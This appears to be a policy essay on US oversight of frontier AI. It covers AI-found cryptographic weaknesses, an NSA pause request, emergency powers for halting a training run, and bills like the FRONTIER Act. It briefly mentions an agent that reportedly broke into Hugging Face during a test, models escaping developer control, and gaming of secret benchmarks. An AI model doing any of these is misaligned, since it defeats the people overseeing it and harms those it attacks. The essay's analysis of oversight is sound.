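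News coverage that autumn mixed up two separate discoveries. Anthropic published one on 30 November, reporting that its unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical way for a quantum computer to attack the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. At the key sizes used in practice, the method is slower than existing techniques, according to Asianet Newsable's *NSA Accelerates Move to Post Quantum Encryption for Critical Systems*. Anthropic said the result had lowered its long-term confidence in this type of mathematics, but that the two standards remained among the strongest public-key methods available.

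The other discovery is still mostly secret. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that each company's tests of unreleased models had exposed weaknesses in some cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. Because the underlying mathematics is at fault, a software patch can't fix these weaknesses and users have to switch to another method. The companies did not name the affected methods, but they were probably older public-key ones, since the post-quantum standards replace those.

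| | Published on 30 November | Reported privately to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Who found it | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What it affects | The mathematics behind two post-quantum standards | Some cryptography now in use |
| What an attacker would need | A large quantum computer and a much better version of the method | Not public |
| What it leaves intact | Today's encryption, and the two standards at normal key sizes | The post-quantum standards |

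A US official confirmed that the government's December warning was about the unpublished discovery, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called a discovery by the laboratories "new" and "valid" but said there was no immediate danger, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

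In the most alarming account, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (Axios, 2026), VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. This claim is hard to interpret without knowing how much computing power they meant, because enough would break any public-key system. The danger is serious if the companies meant a month on one of their own clusters, but mostly theoretical if they meant a century on every computer on earth.

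### How both official statements can be true

On 2 December the NSA (2026) told the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. These systems are used for intelligence, military command and weapons, among other things. The agency said the companies' discoveries, alongside quantum computing, were a "significant threat" to the cryptography that protects sensitive information. The same day, in a joint statement with CISA and the National Cyber Director's office, it said recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography now in use.

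Both could be right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the best known attack on a cipher takes 2¹²⁸ steps, and a computer can perform 10¹⁸ steps a second. The attack would take about 11 trillion years. An AI model then finds a method that needs only 2¹⁰⁰ steps, making the attack about 270 million times faster. Mathematicians would call that a spectacular break, but the attack would still take 40,000 years, so bank accounts would remain safe. If another model then finds an improvement of the same size, the attack takes 2⁷² steps, or 79 minutes. After the first discovery, an official could truthfully say that there was no immediate threat and that everyone should start replacing the cipher.

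The two statements also had different readers, and the NSA was writing mainly for people with long-lasting secrets. Foreign governments copy encrypted messages now and hope to read them later. An agency might need to keep a list of American informants secret for 30 years but take three years to change its encryption. If an adversary breaks the old method in ten years, it can read everything it copied during those first three years two decades too soon. An online shopper who changes a password next month has much less to lose.

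Even so, the phrase "immediate and widespread" doesn't exclude an immediate threat to a few valuable targets, such as a key that a rich state would spend a fortune to break. The government has not said whether it meant to leave that possibility open.

The agencies explained little of this, leaving the public to guess. Cryptocurrency prices plunged, and some people tried to infer which encryption methods had been broken from the NSA's guidance, which told operators to find and remove several kinds of encryption, including some that websites commonly use. But those methods already lacked approval for government use, as Matishak and Martin note, so their presence on the list is weak evidence that they were broken. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

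### The request to pause

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency had made the request some weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to small teams that coordinated closely with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei also reports a request to pause and adds that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. Neither the NSA nor the companies appear to have publicly confirmed the request, but separate reports by two news organisations make it fairly credible.

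It is less clear whether the companies obeyed. In their statement of 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and added safeguards against developing new attacks on common encryption. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The news agency AFP took this as apparent confirmation that they were still running tests, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). But the companies could have defended the research in principle even if they had paused some of it or moved it to the small teams that the NSA wanted.

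Clayton, the DNI, replied the same day that it was "critical" for the companies to act responsibly, as they had promised in the White House Accord, and that their cooperation with the government was essential to national security (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). Nothing reported about the Accord commits a company to pausing research, but by citing it, Clayton suggested that the administration reads the companies' general promise of responsible conduct to cover much more than audits and internal controls.

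The NSA has dealt with a private company's cryptographic discovery in this way before. In 1974, while designing a cipher that later became a US government standard, IBM researchers discovered a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and strengthened their cipher against it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the attack secret. Academic researchers rediscovered and published it around 1990, and IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed the story in 1994. The secrecy kept the attack from other countries, but it also let other designers build ciphers that were vulnerable to it, such as the Japanese cipher FEAL. In 2026, within months of learning about the weaknesses, the government told users to change their encryption, so defenders gained something from the secrecy too.

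### Models reportedly held back

In the same article, VandeHei makes the broader claim that the NSA "occasionally slows" unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". If he is right, the government has been secretly doing what section 3(c) of the June order says the order doesn't authorise.

The claim comes from one outlet, Axios, and VandeHei names no model, company, date or legal power. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the claim the same day but attributed it to Axios, so it isn't independent confirmation. Neither the White House nor any developer appears to have publicly confirmed or denied the claim by early December.

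The wording is also ambiguous. "Pulled back" might refer to the June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had already released. "Rejected" might mean that the government declined to buy a model, that testers asked for better safeguards, or that an official told a company not to release it. The NSA would be giving a developer free expert help if it found a fault and the developer delayed the launch for two weeks to fix it, but it would be acting as a licensing authority if it stopped the launch without giving a reason.

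### What could make a request binding

The NSA can't fine a developer that ignores it, but other officials control export licences and Pentagon contracts. Campus Technology also lists research funding and classified work as sources of government leverage. After Anthropic's disputes with the departments that control the licences and contracts, a developer can feel pressure in a call about encryption even if nobody mentions these powers.

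Companies may also agree because they think the request is sensible. A laboratory that had found a way to weaken the internet's encryption would not want the method stolen, and might welcome the NSA's advice. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is cooperating willingly or out of fear, and it may be doing both.

Secrecy rules could later make a request legally binding. Under the current classification order, officials can classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government, so they can't simply declare a company's own mathematical result secret. But if the company's researchers join a project under an NSA contract, officials can classify what the researchers produce there, and the researchers could face prosecution for disclosing it. The same could apply to the small teams that the NSA reportedly wanted, if they worked under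 such a contract. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also lets the government stop an inventor from disclosing an invention described in a patent application, but a laboratory can avoid this by not applying for a patent.

The First Amendment sets some limit on informal pressure. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), a gun-rights group claimed that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views. The Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce a private company in order to punish or suppress speech, and it considered whether the company could reasonably have seen the official's conduct as a threat. If the NSA had hinted that Anthropic would lose its export licences for publishing a mathematical paper, Anthropic would have a strong case. Its case would be weaker if the NSA had asked it to stop running experiments on its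 own computers, since a court might not regard those experiments as speech.

Anthropic or OpenAI would probably have to bring the case itself. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media users lacked standing to sue federal officials who they said had pressed platforms to remove their posts. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate content, so the users could not show that the officials had caused the removals. A university cryptographer who wanted to read the laboratories' results would have the same difficulty.

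### Who can check a secret request

The intelligence committees in Congress have the best chance of discovering an informal request. The National Security Act requires the president to keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, even those without a signed order. The administration could argue that asking a company to pause research is part of the NSA's cybersecurity work, not an intelligence activity. The committees could still ask the NSA's director about a request, or summon the companies' executives to a closed hearing. Although the committees can't cancel a request, they can cut the budget of the office that made it.

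Presidents sometimes brief only eight members of Congress: the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. The law allows this in extraordinary circumstances for covert action, meaning secret operations to influence events abroad. A request to a company in San Francisco isn't covert action, but George W. Bush's administration also used very small briefings for its warrantless surveillance programme. Senator Jay Rockefeller, who attended one in 2003, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not properly evaluate the programme without consulting staff or experts. Few members of Congress could judge a new result in number theory without help, so a limited briefing on the encryption findings would leave them largely dependent on the NSA.

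Executive Order 14409 adds nothing to these checks. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and accountability gaps in Trump's new AI executive order* notes that the order requires no unclassified summaries for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The December joint statement does promise that the agencies will keep working with Congress, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

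The NSA's inspector general can investigate whether staff misused their position, even if they did so only by telephone. Inspectors general can read classified files and report to Congress, but they can't release a model or compensate its developer. Their independence is also limited, as Trump showed in January 2025 when he dismissed about 17 of them across the government in one night. An NSA employee who objected to a request could complain through a protected channel. That channel is only for the intelligence agencies' staff and contractors, so an AI researcher at a company with no such contract could not use it.

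Freedom-of-information law is much weaker here. It covers government records, but not a company's notes or unrecorded conversations. Agencies can also withhold classified records, confidential business information and anything that another statute protects. One such statute, the National Security Agency Act of 1959, protects almost all information about the NSA's activities. After hackers in China attacked Google in 2009 and 2010, a privacy group asked the NSA for records of its reported cooperation with the company. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. NSA* (2012), the appeals court in Washington let the agency refuse to say whether it had such records. A journalist who asked about a pause in encryption research would probably get the same answer.

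If a company sued, the government could use the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence from a court when disclosure would endanger national security. The leading case is *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three civilians had died when a military aircraft crashed while testing secret equipment, and their widows asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. Decades later, one victim's family obtained a declassified copy and found evidence of negligence but no details of the secret equipment.

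The head of the responsible department must personally consider the matter before formally claiming the state secrets privilege. The privilege removes only the secret evidence, but a judge may have to dismiss the case if neither side can argue it without that evidence. A company that could produce an official's email threatening its contracts might win without discussing any cryptography. If the government's defence was that the mathematics was too dangerous to pursue, the court might never decide the case.

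### Secrecy or published criteria

There is a strong case for keeping the technical details secret. If the NSA published its benchmark, a hostile government could use it to improve its own models, and a developer could train a model to score misleadingly well or badly. Even revealing that an encryption weakness exists helps rivals, because it tells them that a search will succeed. The companies withheld their exact discovery timelines as well as their methods, perhaps because dates would hint at how much work the search takes. They also need time to protect themselves, and expect to finish changing their systems in the first half of 2027.

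But a secret threshold can also produce mistakes that nobody outside the government can find. In a hypothetical case, the NSA designates any model that solves at least half of its hacking tasks, and a model's true success rate is 45 percent. The model would have about a 32 percent chance of crossing the threshold by luck on a test of 40 tasks, but under 3 percent on a test of 400. A developer that saw only the designation could not tell which test the NSA had used, and the order provides no appeal.

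Secrecy also makes favouritism easier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could comment on the draft framework, while smaller developers had to guess what was in it. Officials who disliked a company could delay its model by 30 days and let a rival's through, and neither company would know how the other had been treated. On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration what its criteria were, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal or fix a problem. They said the reply could include a classified annex if necessary, and warned that unpredictable restrictions could push customers towards Chinese models.

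Attackers would learn very little from most of what the senators asked for. The NSA could publish the number of tasks in its benchmark, the margin of error, a deadline for each decision and the name of an official outside the agency who hears appeals, while keeping the tasks secret. The Brennan Center wants Congress to set testing standards and establish clear accountability. Congress could also require the government to publish yearly totals of the models it has tested, delayed and asked companies to withdraw. It already requires published totals for the secret court that approves national security surveillance, and similar figures for AI would show how many models Axios meant by "several models."

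## A worked case, and the arguments for and against governing by order

Suppose the Director of National Intelligence briefs the president at 6 p.m. on a Friday. An American laboratory has almost finished a four-month training run in Iowa. The agencies judge with moderate confidence that by 6 p.m. on Monday the laboratory will have a model able to disable critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water plants. They add that a foreign intelligence service may try to steal the model. Congress can't pass a law in the 72 hours the president has to act.

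### Seventy-two hours

The president should first ask how likely the danger is. The phrase "moderate confidence" doesn't give the likelihood, because analysts could use it for a 30 percent chance or a 90 percent one.

He also needs to know that the laboratory already has copies of the partly trained model. Developers regularly save these copies, called checkpoints, so that a hardware fault doesn't destroy months of work. With three days left of a 120-day run, the latest checkpoint has had 97.5 percent of the training. It may be almost as dangerous as the finished model, and a spy could steal it on Friday night even if the chips were switched off.

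| Instrument | What it could lawfully order | How soon it would bite | Weakest legal point | If the firm refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request under Executive Order 14409 | Nothing; officials can ask for a pause and offer the NSA's help in guarding the weights | Hours, if the laboratory agrees | A threat could make the request unlawful coercion | No penalty |
| New executive order without a statute | Agencies to warn utilities and help defend them | On signature | No power over the laboratory | No penalty |
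| Export-control directive | The laboratory to keep the weights from foreigners, including its own engineers | Hours | Doesn't cover training by Americans at home | Up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation |
| Emergency declaration with IEEPA | The laboratory to end specified dealings with foreigners, such as a suspect contractor | Same day | No foreign interest in the training run itself | Up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation |
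| Defense Production Act (DPA), priority order | The laboratory to put Pentagon work on its chips first | About 12 hours at the earliest | The Pentagon must really need the chips | Up to a year in prison; a court can order compliance |
| DPA, information demand | A report on the run and its security | Probably days | Must serve the Act or a study of defence industry | Up to a year in prison |
| Section 706 of the Communications Act | Network operators to cut the data centre's connections | Hours | Requires a state or threat of war | Little effect, if the network operators obey |
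| Grid security order | Grid operators to protect their equipment | Hours | An attack on the grid must be imminent | The order doesn't involve the laboratory |
| Exclusion from government purchasing | Agencies and contractors to stop using the laboratory's products | Days | No power over private training | It loses contracts |
| Seizure without a statute | Probably nothing | Hours | The steel seizure case | Agents could enter by force, and the laboratory could sue |

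The grid security order comes from a 2015 addition to the Federal Power Act. If the president finds that a cyberattack on the grid is imminent, the Energy Secretary can order grid operators to take protective measures for up to 15 days at a time. This may be the president's most useful power here, because it protects a likely target and the president can use it without the laboratory's help. The 12-hour figure for the DPA comes from the Commerce Department's rules, which normally give a company two or three weeks to accept or reject a priority order but allow a much shorter deadline for an imminent hazard.

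None of these instruments clearly lets the president order an American company to stop training a model in the United States. He could come closest by combining two. An export-control directive would forbid the laboratory to show the weights to foreign engineers. This would have a firmer legal basis than Lutnick's June letter, which also restricted people who only used a model. But the laboratory could remove those engineers and continue training with American staff. A priority order could then require the laboratory to use its chips for Pentagon work instead, if the Pentagon had enough real work ready by Saturday.

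The laboratory would probably cooperate before it came to that, since it doesn't want a foreign intelligence service to steal its most valuable asset. The president may do better to let the run continue than to ask the laboratory to stop it. He could ask the laboratory to disconnect the data centre from the internet, limit access to a few people, finish the training and let CAISI and the NSA test the model before anyone else uses it.

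Even a complete pause would be cheap if it were short. Suppose the run uses 100,000 chips that cost $2.50 an hour each. Idle chips would cost $6 million a day, or $84 million over two weeks. If the pause would prevent an attack costing $20 billion, it is worth ordering when the chance of that attack is above 84 million ÷ 20 billion, or about 0.4 percent. Over six months, the idle chips would cost about $1.1 billion, and if the laboratory also lost $10 billion of business to its rivals, the threshold would rise to about 55 percent. Moderate confidence may be enough to justify a two-week pause, but the president would need much better evidence for a long one.

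If the laboratory refused and sued, a judge could block the order before Monday evening, but few would do so over a weekend, with little evidence before them and officials warning of blackouts. Even an unlawful order would therefore probably stay in force for the full 72 hours. Its legal weaknesses would start to matter in the following weeks, when the president had to explain why the restriction should continue.

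### Changing one fact at a time

If the laboratory is in Shenzhen, the president has more legal power but less control over the training run. IEEPA and the export-control laws clearly let him forbid Americans to supply the laboratory. If it rents its chips from an American cloud company, one order to that company could end the run the same evening. If it owns the chips, a ban on new sales would have no effect before Monday. He could approve a secret operation to disrupt the data centre. The law on covert action requires him to sign a written finding, but in an emergency he can decide first and put the decision in writing within 48 hours. An attack on a Chinese data centre could start a much larger conflict, and many governments would dispute that a training run is an imminent attack justifying self-defence.

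If the laboratory has already published the weights, an order against it is nearly useless. If people had made 5,000 copies and officials got 99 percent of them deleted, 50 would remain, and an attacker needs only one. A president could still try to make American websites remove the file, but a court might block this under the exemption for informational materials. He would do better to protect the targets by warning utilities, using the grid order, and using priority orders to obtain replacement equipment and repair services.

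The warning could also be wrong. The model might write good attack code on a test but fail against a real power plant, or the foreign service might have had no plan to steal it. The order could still have been lawful, because judges generally assess what officials knew at the time. The laboratory would probably have to bear its losses. A president who stops the run may never find out that the warning was wrong. If no attack happens, officials can claim they prevented one, and they will trust the same kind of evidence next time. Officials could find out whether the agencies were right by finishing the run on an isolated system and testing the result.

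### The argument for acting by order

Some scholars of emergency power would let the president decide such a case largely alone. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that judges and legislators should defer to the executive in an emergency, because it can act faster and knows more, and because they are unlikely to balance security against liberty any better. Applied to frontier AI, the argument has four premises:

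1. A dangerous model can appear faster than Congress can pass a law.
2. The key facts are secret, and the president can see them.
3. Existing statutes already give him enough power.
4. He can reverse his mistakes.

The Trump administration makes a related case, mainly against heavy regulation. Trump sees AI as critical to global competition and an engine of the stock market, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). His administration prefers what he called "tremendous self-policing" and promises to enforce existing laws strictly against companies that behave badly, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. When the White House asked Congress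 for a law in March 2026, it wanted a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. On this view, a few strong powers for rare emergencies do less damage than permanent rules for everyone.

Congress has been slow. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it up. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the House Science Committee approved eleven of the resulting bills in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*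 (2026) reports that Speaker Mike Johnson said that month that Congress could not rush AI legislation.

Lawmakers also lack technical help, because Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s. FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* describes a bill to create a successor that would answer members' questions within two weeks. That would be a great improvement, but two weeks would still be too long for the 72-hour case.

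The strongest objection is that Congress could pass one law before any emergency that lets an official act within hours, as it did for the electricity grid in 2015. A defender of executive action can reply that a president can't use a law that doesn't exist yet. That is a good answer on the Friday evening, unless the president spent the previous year resisting such a law.

Secrecy gives the president an advantage, since he can read a spy's report that no senator has seen. But in this case the laboratory also has secret information about what its latest checkpoint can do and who has access to it. If officials showed the warning to some of the laboratory's staff, they could correct a mistake in the intelligence. Officials might hesitate because a spy could be working there. That is a reason to limit who sees the evidence over the weekend, but not to keep it from judges and the intelligence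 committees afterwards.

The claim about existing statutes is the weakest of the four. Those statutes work well against foreign customers, suppliers and investors, but poorly against an American company training a model with its own chips. Senator Bernie Sanders said in December 2026 that the government should treat AI development as a national emergency, according to the Associated Press. Declaring one would give the president little more power over the run in Iowa than he already had. Defenders could answer that the gaps may not matter in practice because companies usually obey and judges hesitate to intervene, but they would then be relying on the company's fear of officials rather than on powers Congress authorised.

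A president has good reason to act early when the evidence is uncertain, because an order can be withdrawn in a day and nobody can take back stolen weights. However, withdrawing the order doesn't undo its effects. Customers may have moved to another supplier, and foreign engineers may have taken jobs elsewhere. Someone also has to want the order withdrawn. Customers and security experts pressed for the return of Anthropic's models in June 2026, but an unreleased model would have no customers to complain about a ban.

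Together, the premises make a good case for giving someone the power to impose a short pause quickly. They don't show that this person should act without rules from Congress or decide alone how long the pause lasts.

### What Congress is considering

The most developed alternative is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its duties increase with a company's size over the previous three years.

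- All of these developers would have to report serious incidents and publish information about each new model, including its risks.
- Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending would also need a published safety plan and a yearly outside audit.
- Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending would have to give a licensed independent verifier access to their records at any time.

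Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Under the bill, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in a particular way, such as by providing help with a cyber weapon that isn't publicly available, launching a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

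The Secretary would clearly have authority to act in the 72-hour case, because the power covers development and internal use as well as release. He could issue a provisional order on Friday evening without warning the laboratory if he explained in writing why there was no time. He could also let training continue only under specified security measures, which would protect the checkpoint better than a simple stop. Anyone who defied him would risk a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day and, for a wilful violation, up to ten years in prison.

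A provisional order would last at most 45 days. If the laboratory asked for a hearing on the first day, the Secretary would have to decide by about day 31, and the order would lapse a week later unless he replaced it with a final one. He would have to show the laboratory everything he had relied on and prove that the evidence was adequate. A final order would last 90 days, and he could renew it only by making a new finding based on the latest facts. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days, with a classified annex if necessary.

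The bill has some gaps. Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, unless the challenger argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. An eighteen-day ban like the one in June might therefore never reach an ordinary court hearing. The requirement to share evidence makes no exception for classified material, which could discourage a Secretary from relying on a spy's report. A verifier that discovers an imminent danger has 72 hours to tell the Secretary, so it could meet the deadline and still report the danger after the training run had finished.

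Obernolte and Trahan also wrote that section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In Jackson's terms, a president who ignored this would be acting at the lowest ebb of his power. But the clause covers only restrictions made for that reason. A Secretary who instead cited foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick did, could argue that it didn't apply.

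Supporters of independent testing also want the government to be able to act sooner. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of competing private verifiers, praised the bill but asked for tools to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* similarly argues that the government would see a lot under the bill but could "still only act on large events".

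Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to shut down AI systems, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the DNI (Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). It covers systems that cost over $100 million to train. If the operator sells access, it must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents during structured tests. Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, but that break-in began during a test of an unreleased model. The same limits would probably exclude the laboratory in Iowa.

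| Bill | What it would do | Would it cover the 72-hour case? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model over an imminent catastrophic risk | Yes | In House committees; Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Let Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents | Probably not | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
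| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Make the Energy Department test advanced systems, with fines of at least $1 million a day for noncompliance | Probably not, because it sets up a testing programme | In the Senate Commerce Committee since September 2025 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency exists | Probably, by pausing such training runs in general | Introduced in both houses in September 2026 |

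The testing bill comes from Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican (Legisletter, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). In September 2026, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill of theirs (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wrote the superintelligence ban. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models that can improve themselves until Congress has set safeguards, and that Senator Mark Warner has a plan for NIST to lead the testing and verification of models. Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks (Lau et al.).

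All of these bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Lieu wants to pass his before then. Obernolte had hoped for a House vote on a combined package in December, but he and Trahan now disagree about the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, the act would stop states from imposing new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting requirements on AI developers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the earlier Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but harmful overall because of its sweeping limits on state laws. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues report that she also wants audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and that Obernolte has not accepted her changes.

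Those changes should make the bill more attractive to the new Democratic majorities, but Trump wants a single, light national standard and could veto it. The Associated Press found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law. Public opinion could still persuade some Republicans to support the bill, since 64 percent of Americans in a September poll thought AI was developing too fast.

### The argument for a statute

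Several leaders of AI laboratories have asked for stronger public oversight. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging slower AI development. WLRN reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed. Anthropic has also called for a statute with a transparent process for blocking unsafe models, and OpenAI has published a blueprint for federal rules. Trump replied on 14 September that no industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

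Large companies can benefit from rules that small ones can't afford, so Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable. It is less convincing against the FRONTIER Act, which imposes its costliest duties only on companies that have spent billions. The companies' clearest gain from the original bill would be fewer state laws to follow. It is still uncertain how much federal oversight they would accept in return.

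People who want a statute usually start by arguing that a president can easily revoke a predecessor's orders. A laboratory deciding whether to spend two years on better security wants to know that the rules won't change with the next president. But a durable law can become outdated. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. A dangerous model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, and the law would no longer cover it. Congress could fix this by letting officials move the threshold in both directions.

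Discretion also lets officials reward friends and punish critics. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic as a critic, although the appeals court in Washington disagreed about the motive. The Pentagon relied partly on powers that Congress had written, so a new statute would not necessarily solve the problem. The FRONTIER Act would give its emergency power to the Commerce Secretary, the same official who wrote the June letter. But it would at least require him to give reasons, say what would end the restriction and publish final orders. A company that suspected favouritism could then compare its treatment with a rival's.

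The objection to concentrating power in one office goes back at least to the steel seizure case, in which Justice Jackson suspected that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". A president who can decide which AI models Americans may use has some control over how they work and find information. Civil-liberties groups have also objected to presidential power over state AI laws. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

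But presidents can influence those laws without such authority. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by Musk's xAI and the Justice Department. In February the White House told a Utah legislator that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill there. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

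Defenders of presidential power can answer that voters choose the president but not the heads of the laboratories. If the president can't stop a training run, a company executive decides alone whether to finish it. This is a good argument for public control, but Congress and the courts can provide that too. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written about terrorism, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman offered a compromise in which the president could act alone for a week or two. Emergency powers would then continue only with a majority vote in the legislature, and later extensions would need 60, 70 and finally 80 percent.

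Ending an emergency over a veto now takes two-thirds of both chambers. Under Ackerman's plan, a little over 40 percent of either chamber could end one by voting against the first extension that required 60 percent. In the new House, that extension would need 261 votes if every member voted. Democrats hold 260 seats before the Louisiana runoffs, so neither party could be sure of prolonging an emergency alone. The risk is that a minority could also end a restriction that was still necessary.

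Government by order may also make companies less willing to report bad news. Suppose a laboratory earns $50 million a day from a model and finds a serious flaw. If telling officials brings a 10 percent chance of an eighteen-day ban, reporting the flaw has an expected cost of 0.10 × 18 × $50 million = $90 million. The laboratory may decide to repair the flaw quietly, leaving the government without a warning it needed.

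A legal duty to report doesn't automatically solve this. The FRONTIER Act sets a maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation per day, so hiding one incident for 60 days would cost at most $60 million. With an even chance of getting caught, the expected penalty is at most $30 million, and concealment is still cheaper than reporting. But the bill generally requires the Secretary to give a company a chance to fix the problem before restricting its model. If that cut the chance of a ban to 2 percent, the expected cost of reporting would fall to $18 million, making reporting the cheaper choice. The largest developers would have less opportunity to hide a flaw, because their verifiers could inspect their records at any time.
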